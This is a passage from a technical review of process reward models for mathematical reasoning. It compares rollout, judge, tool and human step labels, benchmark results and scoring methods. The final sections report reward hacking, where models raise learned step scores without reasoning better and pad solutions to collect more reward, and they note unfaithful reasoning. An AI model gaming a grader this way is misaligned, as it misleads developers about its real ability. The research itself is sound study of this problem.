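The training set had 128,000 solutions with about a million steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the completions, and the 7B model was the judge. The first results column gives the average *ProcessBench* F1, and the other two are for the MATH problems in *ProcessBench*.

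| Training labels | F1 | First wrong step found | Flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 30.4 | 21.5% | 77.8% |
| After the judge | 44.3 | 41.9% | 78.5% |
| After the judge and label revision | 57.4 | 55.2% | 79.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement on MATH comes from finding more errors, as one would expect from removing false positives. How the gain divides between the two stages is less certain. The middle row's accuracies on the four test sets imply an average F1 of about 47, not 44.3, which would mean that more of the gain came from the judge. The final score is a large gain for this kind of data but well below the current best. A four-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 85.2 in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*.

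Xie and colleagues justify the revision by arguing that the judge leaves little noise in the labels, so a strong disagreement probably means the label is wrong. Their own test doesn't support this premise very well, since 31% of the judged labels for this completer still differed from the human ones. The revision worked anyway, perhaps because many of the remaining errors were scattered. If similar steps usually have the right label, the model can learn the pattern and predict the right label for the exceptions.

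It presumably can't fix an error that affects a whole class of steps. If rollouts nearly always give good labels to unsupported assumptions such as $r=4$, the model learns to score them highly, and its scores then match the wrong labels.

The judge's stated rule covers only open corrections, where a completion explicitly revises the wrong step. Completions can also reach the right answer without revising the step explicitly, through silent corrections, cancelling errors, guesses or recalled answers, or because the error was irrelevant. The broader prompt may catch some of these cases, but the paper doesn't report results separately for each route.

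One of the paper's examples shows the kind of error that the method does handle. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. Since $10101 = 3 \times 7 \times 13 \times 37$, the answer is 40. One solution treats 481 as prime, but any completion that tries to factor 481 finds $13 \times 37$ and corrects the mistake. The model trained on ordinary hard labels gave the false claim a score of 88.9 out of 100, the one trained on judged labels gave it 42.6, and the final model gave it 35.8.

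### Checking the step with a tool

External tools can test a step without waiting to see where it leads. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GroundedPRM*, have a language model turn each step into a query for Wolfram Alpha, a program that solves equations and checks calculations. The reply gives the step a mark $v$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the final answer gets a mark $F$ in the same way. The reward for step $i$ combines them:

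$$v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j>i} d_j v_j + \beta F$$

Here $n$ is the number of later steps that the tool checks, $d_j$ are weights, and $\beta$ sets the importance of the final answer. The step's training label is the sign of the total.

This check should catch a calculation that is wrong in itself, even if the completer corrects it silently, cancels it with another mistake or never uses it. A search for explicit revisions misses all three kinds of error. The claim that $r=4$ might still pass, because it is an assumption with no calculation to check.

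However, adding the later marks and the final answer brings back part of the original problem. Suppose the tool rejects $p(0)=-6r$, the completer then fixes the sign, and every later step passes. With equal weights of 1, the total is $-1 + 1 + \beta = \beta$, so the published formula gives the wrong step a positive label for any $\beta$ above zero. The team also filters the examples so that each written explanation agrees with its label, which may remove many such cases.

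Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained their model on about 40,000 samples and compared it with versions that used only one source of marks. The combined version had an average *ProcessBench* F1 of 39.7, and the tool-only version had 35.0. The version that used only final answers scored 1.7, which means it accepted nearly every solution or rejected nearly every one. That score is a poor guide to rollout labels in general, since the published *Math-Shepherd* model scores 31.5. A more informative comparison is with the same base model trained on 40,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K, which scored 39.0.

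The tool-only version also missed some simple mistakes. In one example, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 180 and 168. The solution leaves out a factor of 3 when it factors 168 and arrives at 252, which is larger than either number. The tool-only check accepted the step. Wolfram Alpha can factor 168, so the language model probably wrote the query or read the reply incorrectly.

That translation is a weak point of any tool-based check. *LeanPRM*, which uses the proof checker Lean, counts a written proof as correct in its benchmark only if the code compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match the formal proof. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses a strict symbolic filter to check the calculations, so the reward model can focus on whether the reasoning makes sense.

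Graders trained on these labels can also reach correct verdicts through wrong steps. In one *GroundedPRM* example, the task is to find a fraction between $5/9$ and $4/7$ whose numerator and denominator differ by 15. GPT-4o accepted $26/41$, which is too large at about 0.63. The trained grader rejected it and proposed the correct answer, $19/34$, but its explanation included the false claim that $19/34$ equals $1/2$.

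### Completers that habitually backtrack

The reasoning model that passed nearly every step in the *Athena* experiments may be an extreme case, but other reasoning models also correct many of the mistakes they are given.

von Recum and colleagues measured how well nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters recover from damaged reasoning. They took 600 olympiad problems that all nine could solve, cut each model's own correct reasoning at five points, and inserted various disturbances, including a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Each model then continued eight times from each altered prefix. In most cases, nearly all the problems still had a right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Larger models recovered better, and early disturbances did more harm.

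The experiment's design is almost that of an eight-rollout hard label, although the experiment was not about labelling. A prefix with five successes would pass, since a hard label requires only one. If these models were used as completers on problems within their ability, most of the inserted wrong steps would probably be labelled correct.

The exact rate is harder to infer because some of the inserted errors may not be errors. In the problem printed as an example in the paper, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step states that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times the original number, which is correct. The invented fact for the same problem, however, is false.

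Recovery also takes more tokens. Irrelevant text and deliberate errors could lengthen the reasoning by more than 200%, so a false positive from a reasoning model may take several times as much computation as an ordinary label.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning models are less robust. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) changed the number in a model's correct conclusion and gave the altered conclusion back to the model as its first reasoning step. Accuracy was substantially lower than with a correct first step. This is a harder test, because the false step contains most of a finished argument. But a wrong step can still get a positive hard label even when it greatly reduces average accuracy. If accuracy dropped from 90% to 40%, eight rollouts would still include a success 98% of the time.

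### Recovery that leaves no trace

A judge can see explicit backtracking, but Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that many recoveries happen without any visible correction. They inserted an arithmetic error into a model's reasoning, then compared both the conclusion of the reasoning and the model's subsequent final answer with the reference answer. In their main example, the inserted error is $3+4=6$. The reasoning carries it through to a conclusion of \$20, but the model then gives the correct answer, \$18.

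On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases, meaning they gave the right answer while the error remained in the reasoning. They corrected the error explicitly in fewer than 6%. On MATH problems, they recovered silently in 41% to 59% of cases. By contrast, Qwen3-4B recovered explicitly in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and silently in 20.1%. On MATH, it recovered explicitly in 81.9% of cases and silently in 10.8%.

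Phan and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the recovery. The models still recovered on newly written questions, so they weren't simply remembering public test answers. They also recovered when the question was hidden, so they weren't just solving the problem from scratch.

If R1 models behave this way as completers, a judge that follows the explicit-revision rule would miss most of their recoveries. This is an inference, since nobody in this work used the judge on R1 rollouts. A judge that also compared the end of the reasoning with the final answer could catch cases like the \$20 and \$18 one.

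Silent recovery is much rarer when the model makes its own mistakes. When no errors were inserted, the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right in at most 1.9% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections in ordinary model outputs and found none, except where the model had probably seen the question in training.

This difference may matter when choosing a completer. A completer that labels its own solutions has to recover from mistakes it has already made once. Errors in another model's solutions are more like inserted ones, and the completer may detect them more easily. No experiment here tests that prediction on rollout labels.

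*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models recover more easily from larger errors. A glaring mistake may therefore be more likely than a subtle one to get a good label, whereas a human grader is more likely to miss the subtle one. The study also found that changes that made acknowledged recoveries more common made silent ones less common, and vice versa. Prompting the completer to announce its corrections might therefore make a judge more effective, though the study didn't test this.

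### Reward models for reflective reasoning

Stopping the labels at the first wrong step also makes less sense when a solution can backtrack. A long solution may contain a mistake, several steps that depend on it, a correction and then sound steps to the end. *Beyond the First Error* instead uses two rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong (*error propagation*), and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach is right (*error cessation*).

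The quartic problem shows how the labels differ. The rollout column assumes a completer that repairs the sign at least once from every prefix.

| Step | Hard rollout label | Label under the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| The factorisation of $p(x)$ | 1 | 1 |
| "$p(0)=-6r$" | 1 | 0 |
| "The sum is $24-12r$" | 1 | 0 |
| "That depends on $r$, so recheck: $p(0)=6r$" | 1 | 1 |
| "The sum is 24" | 1 | 1 |

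Reward models trained on ordinary solutions handle this pattern poorly. *Beyond the First Error* tested three of them on two sets of solutions with right answers, one free of mistakes and one with mistakes that were later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the mistake-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. The *Math-Shepherd* model accepted 79% and 27%.

The team had OpenAI's reasoning model o1 judge steps by the new rules instead of running rollouts. Human annotators accepted 96.3% of o1's verdicts and explanations, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The annotators saw the judge's explanations while checking its verdicts, which may have made them more lenient.

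The team also labelled about a million steps with eight rollouts each, using a completer it had trained to write reflective reasoning. This took 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, or 83 GPU-seconds per step. In a separate check on 1,000 solutions, two such completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions.

Reward models trained on the same solutions, but with the two different kinds of label, chose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. On solutions from a Qwen model, accuracy was 78.6% with the judge's labels and 76.0% with the rollout labels. The gap was wider on solutions from a Llama model, which hadn't supplied the training data: 51.8% against 43.6%. Most of this advantage probably comes from the judge rather than from labelling past the first error. Keeping the judge's labels but cutting each training solution off at its first mistake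 lowered accuracy on the Qwen solutions only from 79.2% to 78.0%.

Methods that learn from final answers alone have a similar problem, because they also assume that a right answer means right steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails when a later step can repair an earlier one. They propose treating the reasoning as a graph in which the model can add, change or delete statements, and judging only the statements that remain, so that a deleted mistake no longer counts against the solution. The proposal is only conceptual so far, and a program would still have to work out which earlier statement each "wait" withdraws.

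## Testing the labels and the models trained on them

A large labelling run can use thousands of GPU-hours, and it will label most steps "correct" whether or not the method works. Grading a few hundred solutions by hand before training shows which errors the labels contain. The trained reward model needs separate tests, and the two standard ones can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Grading a sample by hand

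Checking the labels requires a random sample of labelled solutions and graders who can mark the first wrong step in each. Sampling whole solutions takes less grading time than sampling single steps, because graders have to read the earlier steps to judge a later one. The graders shouldn't see the rollout labels. The completer should run on every step of the sampled solutions, even if the main run stops at the first step that scores zero, so every graded step has a label to compare.

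Here is a made-up result for 1,000 steps, counting each solution up to and including its first wrong step:

| | Rollouts label it correct | Rollouts label it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Invalid steps | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The labels agree with the graders on 92% of steps, but a program that labelled every step "correct" would reach 90%. The rollouts missed 60% of the invalid steps, and a third of their "wrong" labels are on valid steps. An audit should therefore report separate error rates for valid steps (2% here) and invalid steps (60%). Tests of trained models should also report the two rates separately because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes, finding an error is usually harder than recognising a correct solution.

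Small samples are a problem mainly when measuring how often the labels detect invalid steps. *Math-Shepherd* graded 160 steps. If 10% of them had been invalid, the detection rate would have been based on 16 steps, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 100 invalid steps.

Positive labels based on only one or two successful completions are the least reliable, according to the noise model in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*. An auditor can sample solutions containing such labels at twice the normal rate and give them half the weight in the totals. This usually finds more of the errors that the labels missed for the same amount of grading. The sample still has to include steps with high success rates, because most harmless errors, such as the unsupported claim that $r=4$ in the quartic problem, occur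 in those steps.

The auditor should also compare the position of the first zero with that of the first step the graders marked wrong, as Ding and colleagues did for their four completers. If the zeros mostly come too early, easier questions or a stronger completer should help. If they mostly come too late or never, fewer rollouts or a judge that discounts openly revised steps may help. Splitting the results by solve rate shows whether filtering the questions would remove the problem.

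A developer without graders can run the completer on the 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench*, which experts have already marked. This tests the completer on other people's questions and solutions, not the developer's own. If the developer then adjusts the labelling until it does well on *ProcessBench*, the benchmark is no longer an independent test of the trained model.

An audit of the labels doesn't directly show how good a reward model trained on them will be. Luo and colleagues say they don't know exactly how label noise affected theirs. Jia and colleagues, whose LCA method learns from final answers alone, tested the effect of noise by replacing 20% of the correct solutions in their training data with flawed ones that were still labelled correct. Average *ProcessBench* F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Errors in rollout labels may do more damage, because they are concentrated in particular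 kinds of step and a model can learn to repeat consistent errors.

### Where rollout labels beat human labels

The early papers tested their reward models on how well they selected answers, and models trained on rollout labels did well. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues selected from 256 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model wrote for each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH test problems, majority voting chose the correct answer for 39.4% of problems, an ORM for 40.4% and the rollout-trained PRM for 44.5%. On GSM8K the figures were 88.0%, 91.8% and 93.2%. The rollout-trained PRM also selected MATH500 answers better than one trained on PRM800K.

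Wang and colleagues give two reasons why rollout labels outperformed human labels. Their dataset was several times larger, and the human-labelled PRM800K was a poor match for the test because it contained solutions by GPT-4, while the test used solutions by open models with a different style. They acknowledge in the limitations section that this mismatch may have made PRM800K an invalid comparison, and that the effect of noise in the rollout labels is therefore still undetermined.

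Luo and colleagues used a weighted vote over 64 solutions instead of picking the top-scoring one. Each solution $y_i$ with final answer $a_i$ adds its PRM score $r(y_i)$ to the total for that answer, and the answer with the highest total wins:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{64} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\; r(y_i)$$

A PRM that gave every solution the same score would reproduce the ordinary majority vote, so a weak reward model does little harm in this test.

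The last four columns give the accuracy with PRMs trained on different labels:

| Test set and model | Majority vote, no PRM | OmegaPRM | PRM800K | *Math-Shepherd* dataset | *Math-Shepherd* method, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Gemini Pro | 67.2% | 69.4% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| MATH500, Gemma 2 27B | 54.7% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 57.4% | 55.2% |
| GSM8K, Gemini Pro | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.8% |
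| GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B | 90.6% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 91.4% |

On MATH500 with Gemini Pro, OmegaPRM beats human labels by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. The advantage is small but probably real, since OmegaPRM leads in all four rows.

The last column suggests that mismatched data is not the full explanation. Luo and colleagues produced those labels with their own Gemini model, so the solutions should have matched the test well, but the resulting PRM still did not improve the majority vote on MATH500 with Gemini Pro. However, this dataset may have been much smaller than OmegaPRM's, because testing every step yields fewer labels for the same computation.

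### Where human labels beat rollout labels

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. For the judge's labels, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general 72-billion-parameter model, check the steps of the solutions they had labelled with rollouts. The last five columns give *ProcessBench* F1.

| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
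|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The model trained on human labels is clearly the best at locating errors, even though it was trained on the fewest samples. Best-of-8 accuracy barely differs between the four models, and all of them do worse than majority voting, which scores 66.2%. The comparison between rollout labels and judge labels is the cleanest because only the labels differ, while the human-labelled dataset, PRM800K, also has different questions and solutions.

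Rollout labels do best on GSM8K, where the completer can solve nearly everything, though the averages don't show this. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on Qwen's rollout labels finds the error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and passes only 41.3% of flawless ones. The judge-trained model scores 24.7% and 97.1%, and the human-trained one 35.7% and 87.3%. The rollout-trained model rejects most sound solutions and still misses most errors, so leniency isn't the main problem on hard questions. This is what one would expect if its training data had many valid steps from which the completer had failed to reach the right answer. The human labels cover only MATH questions, but the model trained on them generalized much better to olympiad problems.

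### What best-of-N rewards

The two tests disagree partly because best-of-N checks only the final answer. Suppose that two of eight solutions to an olympiad problem reach the right answer, each by a faulty argument, and the other six are wrong throughout. A perfect judge of steps rejects all eight and has no good reason to rank those two higher. A model that predicts success picks one of the two, and best-of-N counts it as correct. Such solutions are not rare. Zhang and colleagues checked right-answer solutions by hand and found faulty arguments in over 40% of those on Omni-MATH.

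They also measured how often each reward model finds the error in this kind of solution, using the 521 cases in *ProcessBench*:

| Training labels | Errors located | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 22.2% | 65.9% |
| Judge, Qwen data | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Models that are better at finding these errors have lower best-of-8 accuracy. The first column is sensitive to single cases because it weights four datasets equally and GSM8K contributes only seven cases. One GSM8K case moves the average by 3.6 points, nearly the whole gap between the judge and the rollouts. The human-trained model's figure drops to 33% if every case counts equally. Its 16-point lead over rollouts is much less likely to come from a few cases.

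Best-of-8 scores depend little on finding errors, and the results for Qwen's two 72-billion-parameter reward models make this even clearer. The ORM scores 68.9% on best-of-8 and the PRM 69.3%, but on *ProcessBench* the ORM's F1 is 38.9 and the PRM's is 78.3. To get step verdicts from the ORM, the team scored each prefix as if it were a whole solution.

Best-of-N accuracy still depends on label quality. Xie and colleagues tested their three 7-billion-parameter models on solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and average best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% with ordinary hard labels to 74.7% after the judge and 75.9% after label revision. The result with ordinary hard labels is worse than using no reward model, since a single solution generated without random sampling was right 72.7% of the time. Even the best result only matches majority voting, at 75.8%. In tests by Ding and colleagues, cleaner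 rollout labels beat human labels at best-of-8, by 70.1% to 69.3%, with majority voting at 68.7%.

A PRM can also do well at best-of-N by acting as an ORM. If the lowest step score decides a solution's rank and usually falls on the last step, which states the answer, the model is in effect grading the answer. Zhang and colleagues counted how often this happens:

| Reward model | Lowest score on the last step |
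|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* data, trained by Qwen | 9.8% |
| PRM800K, trained by Qwen | 26.8% |
| *Math-Shepherd*, published model | 44.5% |
| EurusPRM, two versions | 52.9% and 54.6% |

They conclude that optimising for best-of-N has turned some PRMs into outcome graders. This fits EurusPRM, which derives its step scores from an ORM. But the counts don't show that rollout labels cause the shift. The models in the lowest and third-lowest rows of this table were trained on the same rollout dataset, and Qwen's version has a smaller share than the model trained on human labels, so the base model and training must matter a lot. Also, some solutions do go wrong at the last step, so their lowest score belongs there.

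### Turning step scores into one score

The right way to combine step scores depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is valid, and the minimum is the score of the weakest step. The last score alone would not measure whether the earlier steps are valid.

Scores learned from rollouts estimate the chance of success from the prefix so far. The last one already takes account of the whole solution, while the early ones mostly reflect how hard the question looked before the work was done. Consider two four-step solutions to the same problem:

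| | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, unusual method | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer, familiar method | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.118 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The product and the minimum both give the wrong answer. They penalise the first solution because it looked unpromising at the start, even though its later steps resolved the doubt. The product also counts the same doubt several times, because neighbouring estimates depend on each other.

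Qwen's best-of-8 results agree with this reasoning for the models the team trained itself:

| Training labels | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| Judge, Qwen data | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

Using the last score lifts the second model above majority voting. But on the same test, the last score never gave the best result for three published rollout-trained models, the *Math-Shepherd* one and two from the RLHFlow project. With one of them, it got 63.1%, compared with 64.9% for the product. A developer should try all three scoring methods on held-out problems.

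The last step's label is just the answer check, so a developer who uses only that step's score is using the PRM as an ORM. Rollout labels may still help the model learn, but the fair comparison is then with an ORM trained on the same solutions, which needs no completions.

The kind of label matters more in search, which has to rely on the intermediate scores. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi used Qwen's released 7B PRM to guide tree search and found no statistically significant improvement over best-of-N, though the search used more compute. The PRM estimated the chance of success poorly and became less reliable deeper into a solution. The study covers only 23 problems, so it could have missed a modest gain. Qwen's PRM was also trained to judge correctness, and Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, consider value models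 better suited to search.

### Keeping only the labels a judge agrees with

Zhang and colleagues combined their two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This cut 860,000 solutions to about 350,000. *ProcessBench* F1 rose from 40.1 to 46.3, but best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed, at 65.7%.

Training on the judge's labels for all 860,000 solutions gave a score of 46.5, so at this scale the filter did no better than using the judge's labels alone. The filter cut the training data by 60%, but only after both the rollouts and the judge had labelled every solution. The rollouts may contribute more in larger datasets. Qwen's released 7B model, trained on 1.5 million filtered samples, scores 73.5, while the 72B judge scores 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself. A model trained only to reproduce the judge's labels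 would be unlikely to beat the judge by 12 points, though the 7B model also started from a model specialised in maths.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with little human input, that automatic feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. For the same reason, the judge that filtered the labels shouldn't also audit them. People should do that, or at least a model from a different family.

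### Results from 2026

Newer base models have changed the alternatives to rollout labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways of getting Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, to judge reasoning steps. The second uses Ding and colleagues' SCAN method, and the third rewards the model only for judging correctly whether a whole solution is right.

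| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| SCAN rollout labels | 81.3 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| Outcome-only training | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |

Rollout labels improved the model by 16.5 points on grade-school problems but made it 12 to 13 points worse on the olympiad sets. The labels may not be the only cause of that drop. SCAN models output a score directly, whereas the other two methods let the model write out its checks before giving a verdict, which probably helps most on hard problems. Even so, a developer now has to show that a rollout-trained grader beats the same model with a good prompt, which was easy to do in 2023.

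Outcome-only training needed just 3,200 solutions and came close to much larger models that received only a prompt, GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3). OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini has the highest score in the comparison, at 87.9. Some strong systems still use rollout labels, but combine them with a judge. The 32-billion-parameter version of *GenPRM*, for example, scores 77.6.

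The method's success depends on a close link between valid steps and right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision* gives a lower bound on how much the model's written reasoning $Z$ must reveal about the step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

Here $I$ measures shared information and $H$ measures uncertainty. $D$ is whether the solution is right, and $R$ is what the model has extracted from the solution before it starts reasoning. $P_e$ is the model's error rate at judging whole solutions, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The last term is the uncertainty left about the outcome once every step label is known. It grows when right answers often follow from wrong steps, so the guarantee weakens in the same cases that produce false positives in rollout labels.

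This link is looser in agent tasks. On AgentProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong response in a multi-turn task, outcome-only training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's score only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

### Step labels in the training of language models

Laboratories have been most cautious about using PRMs as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the language model gets many chances to exploit a flawed grader. *Math-Shepherd*, a 2023 paper by a team that included DeepSeek researchers, reported good results with this method. Rewarding each step raised Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while rewards from an ORM raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. But the PRM was less useful for ranking the improved model's solutions. On MATH500, ranking with the PRM gave 41.1%, below the 42.3% from majority voting. Wang and colleagues think the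 PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the model trained with it.

DeepSeek later dropped the approach for its reasoning model R1, and its January 2025 report on the model lists PRMs among the unsuccessful attempts. The report gives three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning; automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale; and a learned reward leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without reasoning better. DeepSeek still thought PRMs were useful for reranking answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. For reasoning tasks, R1 learned mainly from rule-based checks of the final answer.

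*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) supports the worry about reward hacking, but also shows a narrower use for step scores. Training on combined PRM scores made those scores rise while the share of right answers stayed flat. The paper starts from GRPO, a common method that samples a group of solutions per question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If every solution fails, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the answer check. This happened on 42% of MATH questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on 79% of a harder set.

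*VeriGate* uses the PRM only for these all-fail groups. Each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, relative to the group average. Average accuracy over six benchmarks improved by about 12% for the 7B model and 20% for a 1.5B model. The PRMs used included Qwen's and *Math-Shepherd*'s.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting all these sums by the same amount gives the model no advantage, which rules out one form of reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover padding a solution with extra steps. If a stylistic habit adds 0.1 to every step's score, the sum for the first step of a ten-step solution rises by 1.0 and the sum for the last step by only 0.1, so longer solutions can still receive more reward.

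*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, likewise rates answer checks as the safest reward and learned step scores as informative but easy to game. It suggests distillation as an alternative, in which the model learns to match a stronger teacher model token by token. This gives detailed feedback without a separate grader, but the model also learns the teacher's mistakes.

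Rewarding final answers may also teach models to guess an answer and then verify it, because this earns the same reward as deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which studies shortcuts on science benchmarks, makes this conjecture but hasn't tested it with a training experiment. Its proposed remedy is to penalise bad reasoning during training, which again requires a grader that can recognise an invalid step when the answer is correct.
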